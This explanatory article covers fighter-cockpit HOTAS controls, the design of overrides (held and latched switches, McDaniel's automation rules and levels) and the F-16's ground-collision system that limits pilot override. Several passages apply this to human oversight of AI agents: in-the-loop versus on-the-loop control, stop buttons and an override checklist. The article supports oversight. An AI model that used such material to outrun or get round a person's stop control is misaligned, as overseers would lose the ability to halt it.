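# Hands-on-throttle-and-stick controls and the human override of fast AI systems

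## What is hands-on-throttle-and-stick control, and why do fighters use it?

Hands on throttle and stick, or HOTAS, is a cockpit layout that puts the switches needed in combat on the two controls a fighter pilot is already holding. The left hand holds the throttle, which sets engine thrust. The right hand holds the stick, which raises or lowers the nose and rolls the aircraft. Buttons, triggers and thumb switches on both grips operate the radar, the weapons, the radios and the decoys that draw missiles away. The pilot can fight without letting go of either control or looking down to find a switch.

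An early form appeared in the English Electric Lightning, a British interceptor of the late 1950s. By the mid-1990s the layout was standard in Western fighters. AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Working Group 21 on Glass Cockpit Operational Effectiveness* (1996), a NATO review of 19 military and civil cockpits, found that designers of modern cockpits had adopted it almost universally. They did so, according to AGARD, because a pilot in combat cannot safely search the cockpit for the correct switch or take a hand off the controls to work it.

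### What it costs to let go or look down

A fighter pilot in a hard turn needs both hands on the controls. Pulling back on the stick tightens the turn, and the pilot keeps adjusting the pull as the opponent moves. Hard turning also slows the aircraft, so the left hand keeps adjusting thrust to manage speed. The pilot stops following the opponent after letting go of the stick, and thrust stays at its last setting while the left hand is off the throttle.

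Moving a hand is hard work in a turn because everything in the cockpit gets heavier. Pilots measure the effect in G, multiples of normal weight. McDonnell Aircraft Company's *High Acceleration Cockpit Controller Locations* (1975), a study for the US Air Force, reported that pilots in combat simulations generally released weapons at 3 to 5 G. One arm makes up nearly 6% of a man's weight, according to AGARD's table of body-segment weights, so an 80 kg pilot's arm weighs about 4.7 kg on the ground. It feels like 23 kg at 5 G and 42 kg at 9 G, the most that AGARD lists for the F-16. In *Human Factors* (1983), a textbook for US Air Force test pilots, McCloy, Wenning and Stollings warned that pilots under high G may be unable to reach a switch that requires leaning forward.

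A pilot who looks down to read a switch label is not watching the opponent, because the eye sees fine detail in only one or two degrees of its view. At 480 knots an aircraft travels about 250 metres every second, so two aircraft meeting head-on at that speed close about 500. Head movements can also cause vertigo. AGARD's description of the F/A-18 gives this as a reason for placing the main keypad high on the front panel, near the head-up display (a glass plate that shows flight and aiming symbols over the outside view).

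### From the Lightning to the F-16C

The pilot of a single-seat Lightning had to fly and search with the radar at the same time, so the designers gave the left hand a radar controller. According to the *EE Lightning T5 Technical Resource*, which describes the two-seat trainer, the student's controller was the same as the one in the single-seater. With this early version of hands-on control, the pilot could lock the radar on to a target, and the autopilot could then use the radar's information to steer toward it.

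Over the next two decades cockpits filled up with controls. AGARD's plot of controls per crew member against the year of each fighter's first flight rises from a handful in the First World War to several hundred in the jets of the 1970s. SlashGear's *What Does The Inside Of An F-15 Eagle Fighter Jet Look Like?* puts the count for an F-15C at more than 200 buttons. Nobody can search through 200 buttons in a dogfight, so the F-15's designers put the controls that matter most there on the stick and throttle. The stick has the gun trigger, the weapon-release button and a switch that makes the radar find and lock a target by itself. The throttle has the radar antenna control, the weapon selector, a cursor control for marking targets and the decoy dispenser. When the opponent is in sight, the pilot can run the whole attack without looking down into the cockpit.

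The F-15 also introduced grip switches that sent their commands to the attack systems through a central computer rather than directly. With a computer between the switch and the radar, software can give the same switch different jobs at different times.

The F/A-18 relied heavily on hands-on-throttle-and-stick control. It had to fight other aircraft and attack ground targets, often with one person aboard, and it was the first operational military aircraft with a "glass cockpit", in which screens replace most of the dials. Its designers put every control they judged critical for both roles on the throttle and stick grips. The pilot uses a control on the throttle to move a cursor across the screens, as with a computer mouse, and a switch on the stick to control the sensors.

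By the time of the F-16C, whose cockpit AGARD dates to 1983, the grips were short of room for switches. AGARD concluded that the size, shape and position of the switches had reached a practical limit, while the number of functions kept growing. Designers coped by giving one button several functions. Depending on the situation, a button on the F-16C's stick selects the next missile, turns on nose-wheel steering, disconnects the aircraft from a refuelling tanker or changes the method of ground attack.

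Designers had alternatives to adding more shared switches, but none was good enough to replace them. Pilots can't find buttons on a touch screen by feel, and they have trouble hitting the right spot in a moving aircraft. Voice commands let pilots keep both hands on the throttle and stick, and the Eurofighter and the French Rafale use them for some functions. But speech recognition systems make errors, and AGARD noted that people under stress tend to stop talking.

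### How one switch does several jobs in the F-16

Two settings give most of the F-16's grip switches their meaning. *HOTAS Fundamentals*, a community-written guide to the aircraft's switches, explains both.

The "sensor of interest" is the one display, out of the head-up display and two screens, that currently takes commands from the grips. It is marked by a border on a screen or an asterisk on the head-up display. The "master mode" is the overall task the pilot has selected: navigation, air-to-air or air-to-ground. It determines which sensors, weapons and symbols are available. A throttle switch selects two further modes, for dogfights and for missile shots, which replace the active master mode.

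A four-way thumb switch on the stick, the display management switch, selects which display is the sensor of interest. A second such switch, the target management switch, acts on what that display is showing. Pushing it up may mark a target, drop a target the radar was tracking, or change the sensor's mode, depending on the settings. The switch for decoys and jamming, however, works the same way in every master mode and with any display selected, so a pilot facing an incoming missile does not have to remember which mode the aircraft is in.

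The table compares the steps a pilot takes to lock the radar on to a distant aircraft in an F-16 with those in an older arrangement, where each function has its own control on a panel.

| Step | On the F-16's grips | On separate panels |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an air-to-air mode | Left hand slides the dogfight/missile switch on the throttle | A hand leaves its grip and presses a mode button |
| Direct commands to the radar | Right thumb works the display management switch until the border surrounds the radar screen | No step: the radar panel controls only the radar |
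| Aim the antenna up or down | Left hand turns a control on the throttle | Left hand leaves the throttle and turns a knob |
| Mark the contact | Left hand moves the cursor over it from the throttle | Left hand moves to a radar controller |
| Lock | Right thumb pushes the target management switch up | A hand presses a lock button |

With the controls on the grips, both hands stay in place. The pilot still has to glance at the radar screen to put the cursor on the contact, so HOTAS removes the search for the switch but only some of the looking down. The second row shows the drawback. A panel knob for the radar always works the radar, but a shared switch works it only after the pilot has made the radar screen the active one, and the pilot has to remember whether that has happened.

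The time the grips save is harder to determine. McDonnell Aircraft Company timed Air Force pilots on cockpit tasks with several arrangements of controls, but it used a stationary mock-up. The timings therefore don't account for the heavy arms and blurred vision that are the strongest reasons for putting controls on the grips.

### What the layout costs

If the pilot in the example has left the border around the wrong screen, a correct thumb movement sends the command to another sensor. McCloy and colleagues argued that when a control does different things at different times, operating it at the wrong time is equivalent to operating the wrong control. They regarded such errors as traps built into the design and refused to blame the pilot for them.

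By a rough count, the target management switch alone has 48 possible contexts, which gives a pilot a lot to remember. The head-up display can be the sensor of interest only in the navigation and air-to-ground modes, so those two modes offer three possible displays each. The air-to-air mode and the two throttle-switch modes offer two each. That makes 12 combinations of mode and display, and the switch can be pushed in four directions in each. Many of the 48 contexts share a meaning or do nothing, but each screen can show several sensors, each with its own modes, which raises the number again. AGARD listed complexity as the main weakness of HOTAS and urged designers to share switches between functions sparingly, because a pilot under stress has to work them by instinct.

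Some evidence suggests that shared switches lengthen training, but it is indirect. AGARD reported that over the preceding 30 years, pilots had come to need less time to learn to fly, because newer aircraft handle more easily, but much more time to learn to operate the systems and weapons and to use them well in combat. The working group expected total training time to keep growing and raised the idea of training pilots as specialists in a single role. However, it attributed most of the increase to the growing number of sensors, weapons and missions. The trends also cover the whole cockpit, so they do not show how many hours shared switches add.

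*A Conceptual Design of a General Aviation Hands-on-Throttle and Stick (HOTAS) System* (Callender, 2003) describes a much simpler layout for two common light aircraft, a Cessna and a Piper. Even with no weapons or combat radar to manage, the layout needed a "shift" button to give some controls a second function. Callender meant the system to be intuitive for any pilot who knew the aircraft's radios and navigation units, but he concluded that pilots would need training and experience with it.

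Habits learned in one aircraft can also cause errors in another. The same manufacturer built the F-15 and the F/A-18, but the F-15's weapon selector is on the throttle, under the left hand, while the F/A-18's selector for air-to-air weapons is on the stick, under the right. McCloy and colleagues called such errors "negative transfer" and traced recognition of the problem to the P-47, an American fighter of the Second World War. Its flap and landing-gear controls were in the opposite positions from those in the aircraft its pilots had trained in, and a rash of accidents followed, though the textbook gives no count. The P-47 had nothing like HOTAS, but a pilot who works switches by touch alone depends even more on habit.

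A pilot can quickly press a switch that is already under a finger, but can also press it by accident, particularly in turbulence or a hard turn. Designers can make the switch stiffer or put a guard over it, though both changes slow down deliberate presses.

### Fast commands and fast overrides

Every step in the radar example is a command, which the aircraft carries out only when the pilot gives it. If the pilot takes an extra second, the lock comes a second later. That delay may lose the fight, but nothing happens in the meantime that the pilot has to undo.

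Other switches on the same grips are overrides, which are controls that let a person interrupt, stop or replace what an automatic system is doing. The F-15's stick has a switch that disengages the autopilot. The F/A-18's has a lever that does the same and can also lift the computer's limit on how hard the aircraft may turn. The F-16 has a "paddle switch" at the base of the stick that interrupts automatic functions. The automatic system has already started to act when the pilot uses an override, so the pilot has to catch up with it.

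HOTAS helps pilots give commands and, to a lesser extent, override the aircraft. To override it, the pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide to step in and then move a finger. Putting the switch under the finger shortens only the last step. The pilot thinks through a command before starting the action, but has to think through an override while the aircraft is already doing the wrong thing.

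By the 1980s, engineers were building aircraft that strained this arrangement. General Dynamics' *AFTI/F-16 Automated Maneuvering Attack System Test Reports/Special Technologies and Outlook* (1986) describes an experimental F-16 whose computers connected the targeting sensors directly to the flight controls. This was meant to control the flight path precisely "under conditions outside the bandwidth of the human pilot", when corrections have to come faster than a person can make them. One goal was to release bombs in a 4 to 5 G turn as low as 200 feet above the ground. If a fault at that height put the aircraft into a ten-degree descent at 480 knots, it would hit flat ground in about 1.4 seconds. The engineers gave the system automatic protection against hitting the ground rather than relying on the pilot's thumb alone.

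A person is "in the loop" when the system needs their approval before it acts, as when a missile launches only after the pilot presses the release button. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, as with an autopilot. To prevent an action, a person on the loop has to intervene in time, while a person in the loop can simply do nothing.

The same distinction applies to software. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or an email account. A user is in the loop if they approve every command before the agent runs it, and on the loop if they let the agent work and keep a stop button at hand. The button is an override, like the autopilot switch.

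An override that is always within reach can give people real control over AI-flown aircraft and AI agents only if it takes effect before irreversible harm occurs. Intervention time runs from the first visible sign of trouble until a person's override takes effect, and time available runs from that same sign until the harm occurs. If the intervention time is longer than the time available, moving the switch closer to the hand helps only when reaching for it caused the delay. Otherwise, the protection has to come from something other than the person's reaction.

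## What makes a cockpit override work?

### The paddle switch

The paddle switch is a flat lever on the front of the stick, near the bottom of the grip, where the pilot can squeeze it with the little finger while still flying. According to *MLU M1*, the pilot's guide to an upgraded F-16 built for four European air forces, the switch disconnects the autopilot only while the pilot holds it in. The switches that turn the autopilot on and off are on a separate panel.

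In the two-seat F-16, a pilot can also use the paddle to take control from the other pilot. The flight control system normally adds the inputs from the two sticks together, so one pilot's pull can cancel the other's push. A selector in the front cockpit gives priority to one seat. With the selector set to "aft", the pilot in the back can squeeze the paddle to lock out the front stick and rudder pedals. A light marked OVRD then comes on in both cockpits.

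The F/A-18's paddle turns off nosewheel steering as well as disengaging the autopilot and lifting the limit on G, according to flight-simulator users in the forum thread *disable g limiter during whole flight* (2018). That is a weak source, but *T-45C TS, ADV & IUT ENG-13* (1998), a guide for Navy instructors, describes a similar lever on the US Navy's T-45C trainer. The lever is on the lower front of the stick and switches off nosewheel steering and the computer corrections that steady the aircraft.

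When one lever has several jobs, the pilot can squeeze it as soon as the aircraft swerves on the runway or pitches unexpectedly in the air, and work out afterwards which system was at fault. The pilot can intervene sooner because part of the diagnosis can wait. But the same squeeze may turn off something that was working properly.

### Held and latched overrides

A held override, such as the F-16 paddle that overrides the autopilot, lasts only while the person keeps pressing. A latched override lasts until someone switches the automatic system back on.

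Some aircraft have both kinds within reach of the same hand. *TM 1-1510-218-10*, a US Army aircraft manual, describes two buttons on the control wheel. One disconnects the autopilot, which then stays off. The other, while held, frees the control surfaces from the autopilot's motors so the pilot can fly the aircraft by hand to a new attitude.

A held override, which lasts only while the pilot presses the button, suits an autopilot that works but is heading somewhere the pilot doesn't want to go. The pilot can steer around a cloud and release the button, and the autopilot resumes. A held override is poorly suited to a broken autopilot, because the fault returns as soon as the pilot's finger slips. For that the pilot needs a latched override, which stays on without being held and frees the hand for other work. The pilot then has to do the automatic system's job, and remember to keep doing it.

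One way to choose between a held and a latched override is to consider what happens if the pilot forgets about it. The automatic system comes back on after a held override but stays off after a latched one. Coming back on is worse if the system is an autopilot that keeps diving, while staying off is worse if the system keeps the fuel balanced in the background.

Releasing a held override also needs care, because the aircraft could climb or dive if the autopilot went straight back to its old settings. *TM 1-1510-223-10*, another Army manual, describes a held switch that avoids this. When the pilot lets go, the autopilot keeps the airspeed or vertical speed the pilot has just established.

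The type of switch affects how easily a pilot can forget whether an override is on. McCloy and colleagues noted that a toggle switch can stay where the pilot puts it, so the pilot can see its setting at a glance. Push buttons usually spring back, so their position doesn't show what the pilot did. A latched override on such a button therefore needs a light or message to show that it is on.

### An override that gives the pilot more authority

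The paddle switch disengages an automatic system. The F-16's "manual pitch override" instead lifts a limit that the flight-control computer places on the pilot.

The F-16's flight computer limits how far the pilot can push the aircraft. This should prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. If the F-16 stalls anyway, it can settle into a "deep stall" and fall with its nose roughly level, and one of the computer's limits then hinders recovery. According to a pilot's column in Twin & Turbine, an override switch lets the horizontal tail move farther, which helps the pilot rock the nose up and down until the aircraft comes out of the stall. The override position removes the limit on negative G, the kind that lifts a pilot out of the seat, according to *The Case for the MPO (AOA) Switch in the F-16A Block 10*, a game-forum post that cites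 the Air Force flight manual.

Code One (1986), a General Dynamics magazine, told F-16 pilots how to recover from a deep stall. If the aircraft is upside down, the pilot finds the switch, holds it in override and pushes the stick fully forward. The pilot waits until the nose moves toward the sky, or counts "three potatoes", and then pulls the stick back. The nose should swing toward the ground, and the aircraft starts flying again. If the aircraft is upright, the steps are nearly the same, but the stick movements are reversed. One well-timed swing nearly always works, although test pilots had seen some configurations that needed three or more.

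In the same issue, Phil Oestricher, the company's director of flight test, warned that the pilot should let go of the switch once the nose points almost straight down, because staying on it generally puts the aircraft into the opposite deep stall. The extra authority is useful for a few seconds and then becomes dangerous, which is a good reason to have the override work only while the pilot holds the switch.

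The technique also makes this override easier to get wrong than the paddle, which the pilot only has to squeeze. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on an F-16C that crashed near Fresno, California, in December 2012 describes how the pilot entered an inverted deep stall during mock combat. He applied the emergency steps for an out-of-control aircraft incorrectly, could not recover, and ejected below the recommended altitude. He survived with minor injuries, but the crash destroyed the $21 million aircraft.

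### Seven rules for overrides

Joe McDaniel, who worked at a US Air Force medical research laboratory in Ohio, tried to turn such lessons into design rules in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*. The paper probably dates from 1988, the year of its newest reference. He treated automation as delegation, in which the pilot lends authority to a system and can take it back at will. He proposed 16 rules, which he called preliminary, and based them on accidents and on reasoning about the pilot's job. He acknowledged that nobody had yet gathered the data to show how much automation a given level of reliability permits. Seven of the rules bear directly on overrides.

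**The first rule is that the pilot can override, disable or disconnect any automated function.** The pilot is legally responsible for the aircraft, and McDaniel argued that computers fail too often, and too completely, for pilots to accept responsibility without control. When Oestricher first entered a deep stall in an F-16, the manual pitch override did not exist yet, as he recalled in Code One. The aircraft stayed level and quiet at just under 100 knots while losing 1,000 feet every three seconds, and he recovered with a parachute carried for flight tests.

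McDaniel allowed "no exceptions" to the principle that the pilot is in charge, but it could not fully apply to one aircraft he described, the Space Shuttle. The Shuttle was inherently unstable and pilots could not fly it without computer help, so NASA gave it four main flight computers that checked one another and a fifth with separately written software. McDaniel also accepted redundant automation in place of a manual backup, especially where a pilot would react too slowly. Designers have since limited the override in fighters too, as in the F-16's ground-collision system.

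**Rule 12: an override is continuously available, and takes a single action if the function is critical.** Pilots of modern fighters have little time, and McDaniel warned that multifunction screens use it up because the pilot may have to step through several menus to reach one function. The manual pitch override is a borderline case because it is always available but is away from the stick, and the pilot has to find it before the recovery can begin. At the rate of descent in Oestricher's deep stall, the aircraft would lose 2,000 feet during a six-second search. Searching through a menu while the aircraft pitches up and down could easily take longer.

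**Rule 4: the system acknowledges every input in a way the pilot can observe.** A pilot who presses an override and sees no response doesn't know whether to wait, press again or try something else. If the button switches between on and off, a second press undoes the first. The original F-16 stick, which measured the force of the pilot's hand and did not move, showed how much pilots depend on feedback. McCloy and colleagues reported that pilots could not judge their own inputs accurately from pressure alone, particularly in gloves, and that the aircraft was extremely difficult to fly. The manufacturer then let the stick move an eighth of an inch each way, which was enough to make the aircraft controllable. This case concerns ordinary flying rather than an override, but a pilot in an emergency has even less attention to spare for working out whether an input registered.

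The OVRD light in the two-seat F-16 is an acknowledgement of this kind. It also lets the pilot in the other seat know why their stick has stopped working.

**Rule 8. The cockpit shows that a function is in manual.** An acknowledgement confirms an override only at the moment the pilot presses the control, but a latched override can stay on for hours. McDaniel gives the example of a B-1A bomber crash, citing a 1984 magazine report. The B-1A's wings swung forward and back, and an automatic system pumped fuel between tanks to keep the aircraft balanced as they moved. Someone had switched that system to manual, but the pilot forgot, and the cockpit did not show this adequately. When the wings moved forward, the aircraft's weight was too far back, and it stalled and crashed, killing one crew member and injuring another. A second automatic system had made the problem harder to notice by steadying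 the aircraft until recovery was impossible.

**Rule 7: automated functions work alike, including their overrides.** Pilots act from habit under stress, as the P-47's misplaced flap and landing-gear controls demonstrated. The two buttons on the Army control wheel could lead to the same kind of error. A pilot who means to disconnect a faulty autopilot but presses the other button will feel the controls come free and may believe the autopilot is disconnected, but it takes over again when the pilot lets go. Where a cockpit needs both kinds of override, the methods McCloy and colleagues recommended for telling controls apart would help: different shapes and sizes, more distance between them, or a different movement for each.

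McDaniel wrote the rule for functions within one aircraft, but pilots also change aircraft. If the simulator users are right about the F/A-18, its autopilot stays off after a quick squeeze of the paddle. If a pilot moved to the F-16 and squeezed its paddle the same way, the autopilot would come back on a moment later.

**Under McDaniel's Rule 15, a function stays in a safe or neutral state after an override until the pilot makes a first control input.** Pilots always need time to take over a system's work after stopping it. McDaniel estimated that intervening takes about one second for a pilot already watching the system and several seconds for one busy with something else. His Rule 16 calls for the same safe state after a failure, and a cue for the pilot to take over.

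McDaniel described an unnamed aircraft whose switch to manual control sometimes worked only in part, leaving the pilot with neither a working automatic system nor a working manual one. The backup was also hard to fly, and air crews lost some of these aircraft while practising with it. He concluded that the backup was more dangerous than having none.

The difficulty with Rule 15 is that a neutral state isn't always safe. An aircraft in steady flight at 20,000 feet will usually carry on safely for a few seconds after the autopilot disengages. The experimental F-16 that was meant to bomb from 200 feet had no such margin. For such cases, McDaniel required the system to enter a safe state by itself, and he wanted designers not to automate a critical function that could have neither a reliable backup nor redundancy. He did not explain how to find a safe state that close to the ground.

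### Waiting for consent, or acting unless stopped

The remaining rule, on showing the time left, is easiest to understand alongside McDaniel's scale of automation. Earlier scales dealt mainly with who makes a decision, but his also covers who proposes an action, who consents to it and who can delay it. He described ten levels, with level 0 meaning no automation.

| Level | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
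| 10 | Total automation | The system needs no monitoring or action from the pilot, who can still disable it |
| 9 | Monitored automation | The pilot watches and can stop or restart the system, but not change what it does |
| 8 | Adjustable automation | The pilot adjusts settings while the system runs, as with an autopilot |
| 7 | Optional consent | The system announces an action, waits a fixed time, then acts unless the pilot stops it |
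| 6 | Consent automation | The system announces an action, then waits indefinitely for approval |
| 5 | Optional path automation | The system offers choices and waits for the pilot to pick one |
| 4 | Informed automation | The system halts at certain points until the pilot enters information |
| 3 | Reprogrammable automation | The system runs without pausing, but the pilot can halt, change and restart it |
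| 2 | Operator aiding | The system gives information or suggestions and does nothing else |
| 1 | Operator amplification | The system enhances the pilot's own control inputs |
| 0 | No automation | The pilot controls the function continuously |

Levels 6 and 7 look almost identical except when the pilot does not respond. The system then takes no action at level 6, where the pilot is in the loop, but goes ahead at level 7, where the pilot is on the loop.

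Suppose a fighter detects an approaching missile and its computer chooses a pattern of decoys. At level 6, the computer displays a message and releases the decoys only if the pilot approves, so a pilot who is too busy to read the message gets no protection. At level 7, the computer displays a message and releases the decoys two seconds later unless the pilot cancels. McDaniel estimates that a pilot who is watching the display could cancel in about one second, but a pilot who is doing something else would need several. The second pilot would be notified but could not cancel in time, so for that pilot level 7 is in effect full automation.

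A longer delay would give the busy pilot a real choice, but the missile might arrive first. Level 7 therefore suits actions that do a lot of good when they are right and prompt, and little harm when they are wrong. It suits releasing decoys, because wasting a few is tolerable, but not firing missiles, because one could be fired at the wrong aircraft. McDaniel's Rule 3 also requires the pilot's informed consent before an automated process can fire a weapon, and failing to cancel a countdown would hardly count as informed consent.

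**Rule 14: When there is a delay or time matters, the cockpit shows the time remaining.** Without a countdown, the pilot in the example knows that the decoys are about to go but not whether there is still time to stop them. The pilot may give up while there is still time, or finish another task first, believing there is plenty. Deep-stall recovery is a small, real example of how hard timing can be. Pilots counted potatoes when they could not judge the nose's movement by eye. The main article in Code One warned that a pilot who pulls too early, when the nose has only started to move, may not recover on the first attempt.

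### Accidental activation

The consequences of pressing an override by accident depend partly on whether it is held or latched. Bumping the F-16's paddle, which must be held, interrupts the autopilot only for a moment, but bumping a latched disconnect button leaves the autopilot off, possibly without anyone noticing.

Besides guards and stiffer springs, designers can give a switch two stages. The Army's disconnect button turns off the autopilot at the first stop, and the pilot has to press further to cut the electric trim as well. The F-16's trigger also has two stages. The first turns on a laser if the aircraft carries a targeting pod, and the second fires the gun.

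Another method is to make a system harder to start than to stop. NASA installed an experimental flight-control program on a research F/A-18. To engage it, the pilot had to set a guarded switch and then press a button on the stick, but could disengage it just by squeezing the paddle. A pilot who squeezed the paddle by mistake would interrupt an experiment, but an accidental start could put untested software in control of the aircraft.

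A guard does not always prevent a control from being moved by accident. On 26 January 2015 a Greek F-16D crashed 7.8 seconds after taking off from Albacete in Spain, killing both pilots and nine French air force personnel on the ground. The Safety Investigation Board's *Safety Investigation Report* attributed the crash mainly to the yaw trim, which holds the rudder to one side and is set with a knob on the pilot's left console. The knob is not an override, but it can also be moved by accident, so its designers had put a guard on two sides of it and added three O-rings to make it harder to turn.

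The pilots went through their before-takeoff checklist in the parking area, about 20 minutes before takeoff. While they then waited eight minutes to taxi, the knob moved to its full right position. The F-16 had no system to warn them that the trim was wrong.

The Safety Investigation Board's *Manual Trim Panel*, an appendix to the report, describes a test showing that an object stuck between the knob and its guard, such as a checklist, could produce trim movements similar to those recorded. Air Force Times' *Report misplaced checklist likely caused deadly crash* (2015) adds that the pilot in command had put his flight bag in the case meant for the checklists. The investigators could not rule out that someone had laid a checklist on the console, but they did not prove it. If a checklist did get stuck there, the guard meant to keep hands off the knob gave it something to push against.

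In principle, the pilot could have countered the trim by pressing the opposite pedal hard enough. The trim had moved the rudder 12 degrees, the pedals can command up to 30, and the flight computer adds the two. But the pilot had less than eight seconds in the air to recognise a problem that nothing in the cockpit indicated.

*Cockpit Automation*, a US Navy safety checklist, calls on designers to show the crew clearly which mode a system is in and to warn or guard against entering a mode by mistake. The trim knob had guards and markings, but it was beside the pilot's hip, where it was easy to overlook, and the pilots had no particular reason to look at it again after the checks.

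### A checklist for overrides

These questions turn the seven rules into a test for any override, including the stop button of an AI agent. The eighth question comes from the accidents involving misplaced and accidentally moved controls.

1. Can the person override the system whenever it is acting? (Rule 1)
2. Is the control always within reach, and does one action stop a critical function? (Rule 12)
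3. Does the system show at once that it has received the override? (Rule 4)
4. Can the person see, an hour later, that the function is still off or in manual? (Rule 8)
5. Do overrides of different functions work in the same way? (Rule 7)
6. If the system acts after a delay, does it show how much time remains? (Rule 14)
7. Does the system stay in a safe state until the person has taken over? (Rule 15)
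8. What happens if someone activates the override by accident, and who would notice?

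## Why does the F-16's ground-collision system limit the pilot's override?

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, only partly meets the first requirement on that checklist. The software takes control of the fighter for a few seconds to stop it hitting the ground. In the version that American and Swedish engineers tested in 1998, the pilot could shut the system off but could not roll or yaw the aircraft during a recovery. The engineers had started with the full override that McDaniel's first rule calls for, but limited it after test flights showed how much height the aircraft could lose from a brief movement of the stick.

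### Why warnings were not enough

The system guards against "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, fixated on a target, or unconscious from a hard turn. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses but 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. One likely reason for the gap is that pilots can eject after an engine failure, but have no reason to eject if they don't realize they are about to crash.

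The Air Force tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain why in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react and pull up, so it often comes when the pilot is in control, and pilots learn to ignore it. When the danger is real, the pilot may be too busy, disoriented or unconscious to respond. Extra training did not prevent these crashes either, and pilots with more flying experience were no less likely to have them.

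A warning doesn't help a pilot who can't respond to it. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, describes a 2016 training flight in which a student passed out in a turn of more than 8 G. His instructor, flying another F-16, repeatedly radioed "Two recover" as the student's jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet, but he had no way to move the student's controls. With less than four seconds left before impact, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a climb.

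### From prediction to pull-up

The system grew out of the experimental F-16 of the 1980s that was meant to bomb from 200 feet. Its first version used a radar altimeter, which measures the distance straight down and so could not detect a mountain ahead. In 1992 engineers replaced that method with a digital map of ground heights. According to Griffin and colleagues, the later system works as follows:

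1. Satellite and inertial navigation place the aircraft on the map.
2. The software selects the ground that matters: a fan-shaped area ahead of an aircraft flying straight, a lopsided fan for one that is turning, or an octagon for one in a steep dive, which could pull out in any direction. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each. This reduces the landscape to a single profile of peaks and dips.
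3. The software calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment.
4. It compares that path with the profile. If the path touches the profile at any point, the software orders a recovery.
5. The autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot gets control back.

The third step is why the system can wait so long before intervening. A pilot diving at a target is heading for the ground throughout the attack, so an alarm based on the current flight path would sound on every dive. Auto GCAS uses the escape path instead, so it stays inactive as long as an escape is still possible.

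The prediction has to match the particular aircraft on that day. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an Aviation Week journalist's account of a demonstration flight, explains that the 1998 software simulated the F-16, allowing for fuel burned, the weight and drag of the weapons, and the computer's delays.

The recovery is violent. If the aircraft is upside down with its nose low, the autopilot first pushes the nose toward the sky, which throws the pilot against the straps. It then rolls the aircraft at 180 degrees per second, starting the roll faster than any pilot can by hand, and begins to pull up before the wings are level. During one recovery that the test pilot triggered by hand, a data cartridge broke out of its case, hit the canopy and flew toward the back seat.

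### The 1998 tests

In the autumn of 1998, the Air Force, Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Swedish air force tested the system in a modified F-16D. Over 29 flights they flew more than 350 test manoeuvres, diving at flat ground and mountainsides, to learn whether the system could prevent the crashes that kill fighter pilots and whether it would interfere with ordinary missions.

The team usually set an artificial floor well above the real ground, so that a late recovery would drop below the floor without killing anyone. The test pilot could squeeze the gun trigger to start a recovery early, and engineers on the ground watched the data and could call off a run. None of the pilots would fly a 30-degree dive at a mountainside with the floor set below 100 feet.

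The journalist's flight covered both aims. In one run, the test pilot imitated a colleague who had lost the horizon while wearing night-vision goggles, relaxing his grip in a steep bank and letting the nose drop. Two chevrons moved toward each other on the head-up display, and when they touched, the aircraft snapped upright and climbed. In another run, the system, with its floor at 50 feet, never intervened as he flew about 200 feet above the desert at more than 520 knots, over power lines and through gaps in the hills.

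Pilots had insisted on final authority over the aircraft, so the team at first let them override the autopilot at any moment. Mark Skoog, the Air Force's test director, said that "even the slightest override" in the wrong direction pushed the aircraft below the altitude floor. In recoveries at higher G, a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

In the last demonstration, for example, the test pilot imitated an unconscious pilot, and the aircraft reached 530 knots with its nose 55 degrees below the horizon before the recovery began. The journalist reports that it was descending at about 900 feet per second. At that rate, it would fall another 270 feet during a delay of 0.3 seconds. The actual recovery cleared its floor by 280 feet, so the delay would have left a margin of 10 feet.

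The 900 feet per second looks more like the aircraft's speed along its path than its rate of descent. At 530 knots in a 55-degree dive, the aircraft would descend about 730 feet each second, or about 220 feet during the delay, which is still more than three-quarters of the margin. Both estimates also assume that the override only delays the recovery. The aircraft would lose more height if the pilot pushed the wrong way and steepened the dive, and less if the pilot interfered near the end of the pull-up, because the descent would already have slowed.

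Unlike an unconscious pilot, a disoriented one might resist the autopilot's recovery maneuver. A pilot who believes the aircraft is level will feel a sudden roll as an error and may try to correct it, which would work against the recovery.

After the tests and discussions with F-22 test pilots, the team blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, up to the limit that protects the aircraft from stalling, because a harder pull generally ends the dive sooner. The pilot could also cancel the recovery by squeezing the paddle switch or pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force.

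This arrangement filters out reflexive inputs while still allowing deliberate overrides. A startled pilot moves the stick by habit, but is much less likely to squeeze the paddle or push that hard without meaning to. The paddle also avoids blending the pilot's commands with the software's, which can produce a recovery that neither would have flown.

### What the fielded version allows

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its F-16s in 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the pilot can still disable it or pull harder than 5 G. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 G and levelled off roughly 1,300 feet higher than he would have with the software alone. The magazine gives two heights for that recovery, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the extra pull clearly helped. Lockheed Martin reports that the student who passed out in 2016 also came round during the recovery and added to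 the pull.

It is less clear whether the fielded system still blocks the pilot's roll and yaw inputs. Griffin and colleagues, who were adapting it to older F-16s, wrote that the system's link to the flight controls had to be able to cancel the pilot's inputs "at times". That fits the 1998 lock-out but does not show which inputs the fielded system cancels.

### Preventing crashes comes third

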